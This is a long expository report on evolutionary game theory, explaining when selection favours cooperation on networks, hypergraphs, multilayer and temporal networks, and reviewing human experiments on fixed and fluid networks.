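*Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, by McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, gives a formula for a "rich club" of m hubs that are linked to one another and to everybody on the periphery. With pairwise comparison and summed payoffs, the threshold approaches 4m − 1 as the periphery grows, which is 23 for a club of six. The 3 for a star is the case m = 1, and the star's exact threshold is 7.8 with ten leaves and 3.2 with a hundred. The entry for averaged payoffs comes from putting the star's coalescence times into the corresponding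 condition, under which a larger benefit works against cooperators.

Under weak selection, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in the donation game on any regular graph, so under this rule uneven numbers of neighbours give cooperation an opportunity it otherwise lacks. A cooperating hub tends to have cooperating leaves and collects from all of them, and the leaves compare themselves directly with the hub. Santos and Pacheco's rule also has players compare their total earnings with a neighbour's. Under death-birth updating on a star, however, the hub's income has no effect.

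Selection strength accounts for more of the gap. In the simulations, players never copy a neighbour who earned less, so a high-earning hub almost never copies its neighbours with few links. Under weak selection, players copy a low earner almost as readily as a high earner, and the hub changes strategy by chance long before its higher payoff can protect it.

The simulations and the theory also start differently. In the simulations, half the players cooperate at first, including about half the hubs. The theory starts with one cooperator on a random node, which on a scale-free network nearly always has few links.

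It is harder to say how much each of these differences contributes on a large scale-free network, because no exact theory covers strong selection. Svoboda (2025), in *Structural properties of games on graphs*, proved that determining the fate of cooperation under strong selection is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people follow a well-connected neighbour at all, and a later section describes one on a network with hubs.

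### Who gains when cooperation wins?

If everyone on a network cooperates in the donation game and payoffs are summed over neighbours, a person with k neighbours earns k(b − c), so someone with 50 neighbours earns 12.5 times as much as someone with four. McAvoy and colleagues proved that under three common update rules selection can favour this kind of cooperation only when b exceeds c, so even the poorest earn a positive payoff.

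In another kind of help, a cooperator pays c once and produces a total benefit b, which is split among the neighbours. For example, a blood donor gives a fixed amount, to be shared among those who need it. On a regular graph, this is the same game with payoffs in different units. On a star with three leaves, each leaf gives its whole benefit to the hub, while the hub divides its own benefit three ways. If everybody cooperates, the hub earns 3b − c and each leaf earns b/3 − c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the hub gets 5 and each leaf loses 1/3. The leaves would be better off if nobody cooperated, even though each cooperator produces twice what they pay.

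Selection can favour cooperation even when it lowers the population's total payoff. For the rich club of six under pairwise comparison, the threshold for b/c approaches zero as the periphery grows. For a star with 100 leaves, the threshold is 0.06. Suppose b = 0.5 and c = 1, so that each act of cooperation produces a benefit half as large as its cost. Selection still favours cooperation, and if everyone ends up cooperating, the hub earns 49 and each leaf loses almost 1. The population's total payoff is then 50.5 lower than if everyone had defected. The leaves copy the hub because of its high payoff, which is due only to its position in the network.

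If each neighbour can enjoy the whole benefit, as with a park that one volunteer keeps clean, b only has to be larger than c divided by the average number of neighbours for cooperation to create wealth. With four neighbours on average, a benefit of just over a quarter of the cost is enough. The hub still gets the highest payoff.

In "Cooperation conflicts with equality when allocating public goods" (*Nature*, 2026; *Author Correction*, 10 August 2026), Sheng, Su, McAvoy, Wang and Plotkin analysed who ends up with the proceeds once cooperation is established, the point at which most of this literature stops. They found that cooperation tends to benefit the better connected, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. The rule for dividing what a group produces affects both how willing people are to cooperate and how unequal their gains become. Some rules raise cooperation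 precisely because they concentrate wealth. Joshua Plotkin concludes that policymakers have to weigh the value of cooperation against the inequality that comes with it.

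## What changes when people interact in groups or in several networks at once?

The thresholds in the last two sections come mostly from games between pairs, played on networks made up of links between two people. These links don't show whether people interact in pairs or as a larger group. If Ann, Ben and Carla are all linked to one another, they may have a separate arrangement for each pair or run a single project together, and the network is the same in both cases.

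Group interactions can also produce payoffs that games between pairs cannot. Suppose three people have to move a piano. Helping reduces a person's payoff by 1, and everyone gains 6, but only if all three help. A helper then earns −1 if one or neither of the others helps, and 5 if both do. In games between pairs, each extra cooperating partner would have to add the same amount, but here the first adds 0 and the second adds 6.

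The ordinary public goods game among three players can be built from games between pairs, although Perc and colleagues state that it can't. With a multiplier of 1.5, it gives exactly the same payoffs as a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.25 played by each pair. A group game can't be reduced to games between pairs when the value of one contribution depends on how many others contribute. Even when the payoffs do reduce to pairs, the groups determine who is paired with whom, and that alone changes the results on a network.

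### Every node hosts a group

In the usual version of the public goods game on a graph, each node hosts a group made up of itself and its neighbours. A player with four neighbours therefore takes part in five groups, their own and one hosted by each neighbour, and a cooperator contributes 1 to each group.

The five-node network from the start of the report, a triangle with a tail, shows how this works. Its links are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and nodes 1, 2 and 3 cooperate. With a multiplier of 1.5, the groups pay out as follows:

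| Host | Members | Contributors | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |

Node 3 belongs to the first four groups. It receives shares totaling 4.625 and contributes 4, so its average payoff per group is 0.625/4, or about 0.16. Node 5 belongs to the last two groups and averages 0.25. It earned nothing in the donation game, but here it benefits from node 3, which is two links away, because both belong to the group that node 4 hosts.

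On a large square lattice where each player has four neighbours, this indirect exchange is substantial. Of every 25 shares that a cooperator's contributions produce, 5 come back to the cooperator, 8 go to its neighbours, and 12 go to players two links away.

Under death-birth updating and weak selection, those 12 shares, which go to players two links away, hardly help cooperation on this lattice. A cooperator and its rival for an empty place have, on average, equally many cooperators two links away, so they receive equal benefits from them. The 8 shares that go to neighbours count for a quarter of their value, as the b/c > k rule implies, and the 5 that return to the contributor count in full. Cooperation is therefore favoured if the multiplier r times (5 + 8/4)/25 exceeds 1, or r > 25/7 (about 3.57).

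On the kagome lattice, linked players have a common neighbour, forming a triangle, and so share a third group. This raises the neighbours' portion to 12 of the 25 shares and lowers the threshold to 25/8, or about 3.13. In pairwise games under weak selection, the two lattices had the same threshold because help did not reach far enough for triangles to matter.

Group membership also has an effect under stronger selection. In the simulations of group games that Perc and colleagues review, cooperators do best as noise approaches zero whatever the lattice, whereas in pairwise games the best noise level depends on the lattice. This is apparently because sharing a group connects players who have no direct link.

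### The threshold on any network

*Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026) finds the critical multiplier for any connected network under weak selection. Without selection, strategies spread in the same way whatever the game, so Wang and Su could reuse the coalescence times known from pairwise games and insert the payoffs of the public goods game, averaged over all the groups a player belongs to.

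On a large regular graph with groups of size G = k + 1 and clustering coefficient C, the critical multiplier is

- G under pairwise comparison or birth-death updating;
- G²/[(G − 2)C + G + 2] under death-birth updating.

With eight neighbours on the square lattice, these thresholds are 9 and 5.79. There is a dilemma only if r is below G, so pairwise comparison gives cooperators no support on a regular graph, just as in the donation game.

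On a star, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation in the donation game, but in the public goods game cooperation succeeds on a large star if r > 4, under all three update rules. Death-birth updating illustrates why. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it. Each leaf belongs to two groups, a pair with the hub and the hub's own large group. All leaves receive the same share from the large group and the same benefit from the hub's contributions. A cooperating leaf contributes 2 in total, and it is the only leaf that gets r/2 back from its contribution to the pair. It therefore earns more than a defecting leaf if r/2 > 2.

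That calculation also shows that when r > 4, both the leaves and the hub earn more by cooperating, whatever anyone else does. Selection favours cooperation on the star only once cooperation is in everybody's own interest. Wang and Su acknowledge that a large enough multiplier removes the dilemma, but they argue that the network is still essential. On a complete graph, cooperation never wins, even when contributing raises a player's own payoff, because every defector receives the same return without contributing, and players copy whoever earns more. A network lets part of the return stay with the contributors.

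Joined stars are better evidence that groups can sustain cooperation even when it lowers the cooperator's own payoff. If two hubs with many leaves are linked, cooperation spreads under death-birth updating once r exceeds 20/11, or about 1.82. A hub gains by cooperating only once r reaches 2, and a leaf only once r reaches 4, so when r is between 1.82 and 2, cooperation spreads although everyone would earn more by defecting. With many hubs, all linked to one another, the threshold falls to 4/3.

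The same distinction matters for the paper's survey of small networks. Wang and Su calculated the threshold for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight nodes and found that some multiplier favoured cooperation on all of them except the complete graphs. In the donation game with death-birth updating, more than half of the networks ruled out cooperation. But no group on these networks has more than eight members, so any multiplier above 8 ends the dilemma for everyone, and the paper counts thresholds of up to 30 as relaxed.

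Real networks were less favourable to cooperation than regular graphs with the same average degree. For an alliance network of 16 tribes in the New Guinea highlands, the threshold was between about 13 and 17, depending on the update rule and whether payoffs were averaged. The average group in that network has just over eight members. Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such societies.

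Group play is harder for cooperators than pairwise play when measured by how much others must receive relative to the contributor's net cost. On the square lattice with r = 25/7, each unit contributed gives 20/7 to other people and has a net cost of 2/7 after subtracting the contributor's own return. Others must therefore receive ten times the net cost, compared with four times in the donation game. The advantage Wang and Su find for groups comes largely from the contributor's own return.

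### Links that join more than two people

In the models described above, pairwise links determine the groups. A hypergraph specifies the groups directly, as hyperedges that can each join any number of people. A person's hyperdegree is the number of groups they belong to, so someone in a couple, a four-person band and a ten-person office team has a hyperdegree of three.

A 2024 study derived the conditions under which selection favours cooperation on networks that combine pairs with groups of three. The analysis allows for any arrangement of groups and for rewards that grow faster or slower than the number of contributors. It compares the critical benefit-to-cost ratio on each network with pairwise games only and with three-way games added. Adding three-way games lowered this threshold on only six of the 93 six-person networks that contain at least one triangle, but consistently lowered it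 when two such networks were joined by a single link. On larger random networks, it lowered the threshold in fewer than half of the single networks but in every pair of joined copies. These results therefore show a consistent benefit from three-way games only in communities joined by a bridge, as with the joined stars, and not in networks generally.

Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, extended pair approximation to large regular hypergraphs, where everyone belongs to k groups of the same size. In their group version of the donation game, a cooperator pays c once per group and gives b to each of the other members. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if b/c > k, whatever the size of the groups. The rule for pairwise games still holds because this group game is only a sum of pairwise games.

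In the public goods game, larger groups made cooperation harder. When production is proportional to the number of contributors, the formulas of Sheng and colleagues reduce to a critical multiplier of 2k/(k + 1) for pairs and 3k/(k + 1) for groups of three, where k is the number of groups each person belongs to. With four groups per person, these are 1.6 and 2.4. Both are 80% of the multiplier at which a contributor would get back the full value of their own contribution, so the hypergraph lowers the required multiplier by the same proportion at both sizes.

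Unlike in pairs, the threshold for cooperation in groups of three can depend on how the value of each further contribution changes. If each further contribution is worth twice as much as the one before, the first must be worth 1.22 times its cost. If each is worth half as much as the one before, the first must be worth 3.59 times its cost. Here too, the threshold is higher for groups of three than for pairs.

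The update rule matters as much on hypergraphs as on graphs. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, varied how many groups a person looks at before copying someone, and how many people they consult in each. Under weak selection, these two numbers affect the threshold only through what the paper calls information diversity, the probability that two of the people consulted come from different groups. For a linear public goods game in which everyone belongs to four groups of three, their formula gives:

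| Whom a person compares before copying | Critical multiplier |
|---|---|
| Both other members of one group | 3 |
| All eight members of the four groups | 2.4 |
| One member from each of two or more groups | 2.33 |

A defector always earns more from a group than a cooperator in it does, even at r = 3, where contributors already get back what they put in. Cooperators can therefore have an advantage only in comparison with people outside the group.

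Simulations have produced more dramatic effects. In one model, cooperation on a hypergraph appears abruptly once a critical mass of people cooperate, and in another, groups let cooperators and defectors coexist. According to the review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), neither study was designed to test whether games between pairs could do the same. Spatial structure also supports coexistence in pairwise games, and abrupt transitions are common in systems without groups. The effect of group size also depends on the game. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Group Cooperation on Heterogeneous Higher-Order Networks* (2025), mixing groups of different sizes lowered the threshold in snowdrift games but hardly changed it in public goods games. The review *Cooperation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2025) notes that few researchers have used hypergraphs built from real interaction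 data.

### The same people in several networks

People also have different relationships with different people, such as colleagues and family. A multilayer network represents this by giving the same individuals a separate set of links for each kind of relationship. The layers are connected because success in one can make a person more influential in another. Without any connection, they would be separate models, each with its own game and payoffs.

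In *Evolution of prosocial behavior in multilayer populations* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2020), everyone plays a donation game in each layer with a separate strategy for each, so a person can cooperate at work and defect at home. Their payoff within a layer is the average over their neighbours there, and their total is the sum over the layers. Colleagues then copy the work strategies of people with high totals, and relatives copy their home strategies.

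Suppose ten people form a ring both at work and at home, with c = 1. One person cooperates at work between two defectors and so earns −1 there. At home, one of that person's two neighbours is the only cooperator and gives a benefit of 10, which averages to 5 over the two interactions. The person's total is therefore 4, and colleagues may copy the work strategy even though the gain came from home. Without the home layer, b/c at work would have to exceed 8/3 (about 2.67) for selection to favour cooperation, whereas 1.74 is enough with it.

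Coupling can make selection favour cooperation in both layers even when neither layer supports it alone, as Su and colleagues showed with two stars. The benefit-to-cost ratio this requires is high, however. By their formula, b/c has to exceed about 34 in both layers for ten people, and the threshold grows in proportion to population size. For the friendships among 39 customers of a tailor shop in Zambia, the threshold from one starting position was 93.3 without a second layer. Coupling friendship to work relations, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 30 at work, reduced it to 53.6.

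These thresholds all depend on where the first cooperators are. On six real two-layer networks, Su and colleagues found that for nearly every starting position, some choice of payoffs in the second layer lowered the threshold in the first. But under weak selection, a given second layer doesn't help on average if its first cooperator starts on a random node. Everyone is then equally likely to be cooperating in the second layer at any later time, whoever cooperates in the first, so payoffs from the second layer favour neither cooperators nor defectors in the first. Any boost to cooperation from some starting positions is exactly offset by losses from others. The second layer does help when the first cooperators in the two layers start close together, which may well be common in life, since people who are helpful in one setting may know people who are helpful in another.

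A second layer can make cooperation easier even if it doesn't contain a dilemma. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (Bhaumik and Masuda, *PLOS Computational Biology*, 2026) replaces the second dilemma with a contest between two opinions. Holders of the established opinion earn 1 and holders of the new one earn a different fixed amount, whatever their neighbours think. Each person's opinion payoff is added to their averaged payoff from the donation game, and the total determines who gets copied in both layers. On the same ring of ten, with the first holder of the new opinion next to the first cooperator, the threshold for b/c falls from 2.67 to 2.57 if the new opinion earns 2. The new opinion would have to earn 10.78 to lower the threshold to 1.74, the value in the two-dilemma model.

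A successful opinion can also hinder cooperation. Bhaumik and Masuda examined every two-layer network of six people with every placement of one cooperator and one holder of the new opinion, nearly 2.8 million cases. In 81% of them, the first layer favoured spite instead of cooperation. In another 17%, a large enough benefit could favour cooperation. Among these cases, an opinion that earns more than its rival lowered the benefit required in 37% and raised it in 63%. An opinion that earns less has the opposite effect, so almost all of these cases have some opinion that would help cooperation. On larger rings, the effect fades unless the first cooperator is also the first to hold the new opinion.

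Both models average payoffs within each layer, then add the averages with equal weight. For someone with twenty colleagues and two close relatives, the two relatives together therefore affect total payoff as much as the twenty colleagues do, and a gain at home can fully make up for a loss at work. This probably overstates the effect of success in one setting on the other when people in the other cannot see it. A happy family life can lead coworkers to copy a colleague only if it changes something they can see, such as the colleague's wealth, confidence or standing.

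## Does it help cooperation if people can choose and drop their partners?

In the models described so far, people always keep the same neighbours. Real contacts change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to anyone's behaviour, as when a colleague moves to another floor, and sometimes in response to it, as when people stop lending tools to a neighbour who never returns them. Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025), in *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, call the first kind of change exogenous and the second endogenous. Studies of "dynamic networks" cover both kinds, which can affect cooperation very differently.

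### How dropping defectors changes the game

In a 2006 model by Jorge Pacheco, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, any two people can form a link, and how long it lasts depends on the strategies of both. If links form and break much faster than people change strategy, each pairing of strategies ends up linked for a fixed share of the time. That share is the rate at which its links form divided by the sum of the rates at which they form and break.

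Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose that links form at a rate of 0.4. Links between two cooperators break at a rate of 0.1, so such a pair has a link 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the time. Links between a cooperator and a defector break at a rate of 0.6, which gives 40%. Multiplying each payoff by the share of time that a link exists gives the payoffs that matter in the long run:

| Player | Partner | Payoff while linked | Share of time linked | Effective payoff |
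|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | cooperator | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| cooperator | defector | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| defector | cooperator | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| defector | defector | 0 | any | 0 |

The population now behaves like a well-mixed one that plays the game in the last column. Cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator because it earns 1.6 rather than 1.2, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Cooperators take over if they start with more than half the population and die out if they start with less. The donation game becomes a stag hunt only if links between cooperators exist more than b/(b − c) times as often as mixed links. The required ratio is 1.5 here and would fall to 1.11 if b were 10.

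A lone cooperator still loses because it has no other cooperator to stay with. So in the donation game, this kind of partner choice gives cooperators a chance only once there are enough of them.

The result also depends on adding up payoffs rather than averaging them, as it did for hubs. When half the population cooperates, cooperators and defectors in the example earn the same total. If two defectors also have a link 40% of the time, cooperators have 1.5 times as many partners, so defectors earn 1.5 times as much per partner. Much of cooperators' advantage in this model comes from keeping more partners, not just better ones.

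If strategies change much faster than links, the links are effectively fixed, and the advantage of being able to choose and drop partners disappears. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak found in simulations that their formula holds over a much wider range of relative speeds than they had expected.

In the same year, Francisco Santos, Pacheco and Tom Lenaerts published a model in which people rewire one link at a time. Everyone prefers cooperating partners, so both cooperators and defectors want to drop links to defectors. A dropped link moves to one of the defector's other neighbours, so the total number of links stays constant. When a cooperator wants to drop a link that a defector wants to keep, a Fermi function of their payoffs determines how likely each is to get their way.

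The model's main parameter, W, is the number of link revisions per strategy revision. Above a critical value of W, cooperators eliminate defectors, and this value is higher when people have more neighbours on average. The network also becomes uneven as people revise their links, and it is most uneven at the critical W. Both 2006 models assume that people can recognise defectors without error or any loss of payoff.

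### When the network changes by itself

Exogenous change doesn't single out defectors, so it is less obvious why it should help. Li, Zhou and colleagues (*Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks*, 2016) tested whether it does, using records of who met whom, at a resolution of 20 seconds, among 113 people at a conference, 92 office workers, and 180 and 327 students at a French high school in two different years. They divided each record into windows of between one and 24 hours and linked the people who had met within each window. Simulated players spent g generations on each of these snapshots before moving to the next. The payoffs and copying rule were the ones Santos and Pacheco had used on scale-free networks. The fixed network used for comparison linked every pair who had met at any time during the recording.

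The changing networks had more cooperators at almost every level of temptation, except when g was small and the network changed before cooperators could establish themselves. *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, the version published in 2020, reports the same exception. The comparison is probably biased towards changing networks, because a snapshot has far fewer links than the combined network, and cooperation is usually easier with fewer neighbours.

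Li and colleagues also measured how much a network changes from one snapshot to the next. Their measure is the share of all links in two successive snapshots that appear in only one of them. If the links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 give way to 1–2, 3–4 and 4–5, two of the four links have changed, so the measure is 0.5. Cooperation did best at intermediate values. People tend to meet in bursts with long gaps between them. When the researchers shuffled the records to remove this pattern, the networks changed less between snapshots and cooperation rose further.

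Meng, McAvoy and Li found an exact condition for selection to favor cooperation under weak selection and death-birth updating. In their model, people can copy anyone they ever meet but play only with their current contacts. If everyone has the same total number of contacts, k, the threshold for b/c stays close to k however meetings are timed, even when they come in bursts. Suppose everyone has eight contacts but meets them one at a time. Each act of help then goes to one person instead of eight, but without selection that person still has a one-in-eight chance of copying the helper when they next revise their strategy.

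When some people have many more contacts than others, cooperation depends partly on who meets. Meng and colleagues rate each snapshot of the network by its "hub priority", which is high when well-connected people are active. For a single meeting, hub priority is the harmonic mean of the two people's numbers of contacts. This is 2 if both have two contacts, 3.8 if one has two and the other 50, and 50 if both have 50. In a very large population, this number is roughly the b/c needed for cooperation if all meetings were of that kind.

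Early interactions have the most influence, so cooperation does best when people with few contacts interact first and hubs later. Barabási and Albert's method for growing a network produces the opposite order, because the first nodes to arrive tend to become hubs. When Meng and colleagues activated links in the order the network had grown, the benefit needed to favour cooperation was highest, and when they reversed the order it was lowest. On some fixed scale-free networks, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Activating the links one at a time in ascending order of hub priority, with hubs later, made cooperation possible on all the scale-free networks they generated.

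Real contacts do not follow such an order. In records from an office, a school, an exhibition and a hospital, the thresholds for the original contact sequences fell within the range for randomly shuffled ones. Meng and colleagues suggest that organisations could schedule meetings to favour cooperation, but "early" in the model means soon after the first cooperator appears, and a manager would rarely know when that was.

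Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, did the reverse, keeping the game partners fixed and changing whom people could learn from. This lowered the threshold in contact data from an office, a school and a village, and shorter windows lowered it more. To find out why, they used a lattice where each person has eight neighbours and the threshold is 20.44, the value the finite-population formula gives for 25 people. The threshold stayed at 20.44 when everyone could learn from only six or only four of their neighbours. It fell when some people could learn from many others and some from few, even though the average stayed the same. The drop therefore came from unequal access to information rather than from less information on average.

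Zhao and colleagues also confirm that switching too fast can harm cooperation. When people's game partners and the people they learn from change together, frequent switching can raise the threshold for cooperation or rule it out. When only the people they learn from change, cooperation does about as well as on the fixed network or better, even with a switch every ten rounds.

Uneven snapshots also favour cooperation in other models. Tian, Meng and colleagues (2024) report in *Promoting collective intelligence* that changing networks made up of single stars favour cooperation more than those made up of clusters, although cooperation cannot be favoured on a fixed star in the donation game with death-birth updating. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*. When a lone cooperator takes over a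 network, it does so faster if the network is uneven, which matters when each snapshot lasts for only a limited time.

### What happens when people choose their partners

In 2011, David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis ran an online experiment to test what happens when players can change the network themselves. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design in detail. Groups averaging 20 people started with a fifth of all possible links in place. In each round, a cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, and players saw what their neighbours had done but not what they had earned. After every round the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average.

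In the fixed condition, the links never changed. After each round, the program chose 10% of all pairs in the "viscous" condition and 30% in the "fluid" condition. One member of each chosen pair learned what the other had just done and could then cut the link between them or, if there was none, create one. Cooperation declined over time in the fixed and viscous conditions but remained stable in the fluid one.

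Updating 10% of pairs per round was too little partly because cooperators rarely got the chance to drop a defector. A cooperator could cut a link to a defecting neighbour only if the program picked that pair and then gave the choice to the cooperator. The chance of this was 5% per round in the viscous condition and 15% in the fluid condition. At 5%, the average wait would have been 20 rounds, but the game lasted only about five. The prospect of new partners probably mattered more. Each player had about four neighbours among the 20 players, so in the fluid condition roughly two non-neighbours per round got to decide whether to link to a given player, against fewer than one in the viscous condition. Early on, players who were given a choice created links much more often than they cut them.

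Jordan and colleagues used the same data to test whether cooperation is contagious, meaning that defectors switch more often when more of their neighbours cooperate. Over all rounds together, it was contagious in every condition. Compared with having no cooperating neighbours, having only cooperating neighbours roughly doubled a defector's odds of switching in the fixed networks and quadrupled them in the fluid ones. Yet they conclude that cooperation is not contagious in more dynamic networks, where defectors are fairly likely to switch whatever their neighbours do. Both findings could be right. Jordan and colleagues had predicted that people would ignore their neighbours' behaviour only while many new links were forming, because cooperating could then attract better partners, and the fluid networks had settled down by about the fifth round. Defection was contagious in all the networks,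 probably because cooperators retaliate.

In 2013 Hirokazu Shirado and colleagues varied how often 1,529 people in 90 networks could change partners, and found that cooperation was highest at an intermediate rate. When links changed too slowly, people preferred to have many links, even to defectors. When links changed too fast, defectors re-attached themselves faster than cooperators could get rid of them, and cooperators responded by defecting. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis tested only rates of 10% and 30%, so a decline at higher rates would not have shown up in their data.

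The rules for making links could also explain some of the differences. Wardil and Hauert (2016) point out in *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* that in the experiment that favoured an intermediate rate, people could add links without the other person's consent. This allows a defector to come back. In a 2012 experiment by Jing Wang, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts, both sides had to agree to a new link, and players could see up to five earlier rounds of their neighbours' choices. Cooperation rose even when people could change partners only occasionally.

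Information has a large effect of its own. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014), in *Know Thy Neighbor*, let players cut any link freely but required consent for new ones, and they charged some players for finding out what a potential partner had done. Everyone started with four neighbours and played for 15 rounds, and just under half cooperated at first. These are the approximate results for the final round:

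| Price of information about a potential partner | Cooperators | Neighbours per person |
|---|---|---|
| free | 80% | 6 |
| about half the gain from mutual cooperation | 55% | 5 |
| almost the whole gain | 35% | fewer than 4 |

At the highest price, about 60% of cooperators bought the information, compared with 95% who looked at it when it was free. Defectors had little reason to pay, since they lost nothing by linking to another defector. At the middle price, some groups ended up with mostly cooperators and others with mostly defectors. This resembles the stag hunt that the model of Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak predicts, where the outcome depends on how many people cooperate at the start.

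Advice about partners can also raise cooperation. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, studied 1,024 people in 64 networks and added bots to some of the networks. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, using only local information, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end.

### Walking away

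Moving to another place also changes a person's neighbours, but it didn't help cooperation in the experiment in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015). Twenty people occupied an 8 × 8 grid. In every round they chose whether to cooperate, then whether to step into an empty neighbouring cell, and then played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone around them. About 40% cooperated at first, but this soon fell to around 20%, much the same as in experiments on fixed grids. Small clusters of cooperators kept forming, but they broke up within a few rounds as members at the edge moved away or started to defect.

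A person who moves around a grid has much less control over their partners than one who can cut a single link. Moving away from a defector often means leaving cooperators too, the defector can follow, and the person can't see some of their new neighbours before moving. Both cooperators and defectors moved less when they had more cooperators around them, so cooperators could not keep defectors out.

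The payoffs, T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, probably contributed to the failure too. They amount to a donation game with b = 6 and c = 2, plus 2 points for every encounter. The benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 is higher than the 2 in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis. But with the extra points, a cooperator earns 0 from a defecting neighbour, the same as from an empty cell, so leaving a defector brings no immediate gain. In their online experiment, a cooperator lost 50 points per round for each defecting neighbour and could avoid that loss by cutting the link.

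Changing neighbours is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. In the experiments where cooperation lasted, players could refuse a particular person because of what that person had done, and could do so often enough to matter before the game ended. On the grid neither condition really held. The theory of exogenous change doesn't contradict this, because it concerns people who copy successful neighbours without considering whom to avoid. It predicts smaller or larger benefits depending on who meets when, but has little bearing on players who cooperate to attract partners.

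### Who ends up with the partners?

Partner choice can raise cooperation and still leave people with very unequal earnings. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues note that the fluid networks in the 2011 experiment became more uneven than the others, with longer-lasting links between cooperators. A cooperator earns 50 points per round from each cooperating partner, so one with ten such partners earns 500 and one with two earns 100. In their own experiment, when information was free, the network typically ended as a dense web of cooperators with a few poorly connected defectors around it.

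Partner choice needs some of that inequality, because defectors must do worse for cooperation to be worthwhile. But the inequality also affects cooperators who have few links. How long it lasts probably depends on how much of a person's past behavior potential partners can see. If they see only the last round, as in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, a defector can repair their reputation by cooperating once. With a five-round history, repairing it takes longer.

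Wardil and Hauert found much less inequality when making a link meant giving to another player. In each of 60 rounds, players could add or remove up to two links, and each link cost the giver one token and gave the recipient two. Nobody could choose who gave to them. Groups of about 30 people started without any links, and by the end each person was giving to 62% of the others on average, or 69% if they could see who was giving to them. People received about as much as they gave. Most of the links they added (60%) went to players who earned less than they did, and most of the links they removed had gone to players who earned more.

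Nobody in that experiment raised their own payoff by giving less, because people who gave to few others also received from few. In the version that hid the givers' identities, players could not deliberately repay anyone, yet 71% of the links ran in both directions, more than in random networks with the same number of links. Wardil and Hauert attribute the changes people made mainly to a dislike of unequal payoffs. This dislike seems to have helped sustain cooperation, as dropping defectors does in the other experiments.

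## Do people on fixed networks cooperate when the theory says they should?

People who cannot drop a defecting neighbour can still gain from a network. The arrangement of its links may bring cooperators together, and meeting the same neighbours in every round lets people repay one another. The theory of games on graphs deals with the arrangement of links. For years, experiments with paid volunteers on fixed networks found that this arrangement hardly affected cooperation. A 2014 experiment found that it did when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

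### How the experiments work

Players sit at computers, and software gives each of them a position on a virtual network. Their neighbours in the game are usually not the people sitting beside them. In each round, everyone makes a single choice to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours. They then see what each neighbour chose and, in some designs, what each neighbour earned. Most researchers hide the number of rounds so that nobody can plan to defect at the end. Afterwards, players receive money for the points they earned.

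The control condition keeps the game, the number of neighbours and the information the same, but the software shuffles the players among the positions before every round, so clusters of cooperators have no time to form. If people cooperate more on the fixed network than in the shuffled one, the difference must come from keeping the same neighbours. Shuffling prevents both clustering and reciprocity, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the difference.

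### Networks that made no difference

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues recreated Nowak and May's lattice with people. They placed 169 students from an engineering campus near Madrid on a 13 × 13 grid, each with eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0, so the temptation was T = 1.43 in Nowak and May's units. When the researchers simulated imitate-the-best on the same small grid with these payoffs, cooperation either died out or rose to nearly 100%, depending on the starting pattern.

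The students did neither. More than half cooperated at first, but within about 25 rounds cooperation had fallen to a low and fairly constant level. The same students then played 60 rounds with shuffled neighbours, and cooperation stayed at about 20%. Finally they played 58 rounds on a fixed grid in new positions. Cooperation started at 32% and soon fell to about the level of the shuffled rounds. Fixed neighbours did encourage people to try cooperating, since the shuffled rounds had no early burst of cooperation, but it did not last in either run on a fixed grid.

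The control has a weakness, because the students had already played 47 discouraging rounds when it began. In an experiment on 4 × 4 lattices that Arne Traulsen and colleagues published the same year, some players started in the shuffled condition with no experience, and they also cooperated a lot at first.

Two years later, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues used the same payoffs with 1,229 pupils from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). They placed 625 pupils on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network with hubs, where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation followed almost the same curve on both networks, falling quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%. When the same pupils then played with shuffled neighbours, cooperation started at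 that low level.

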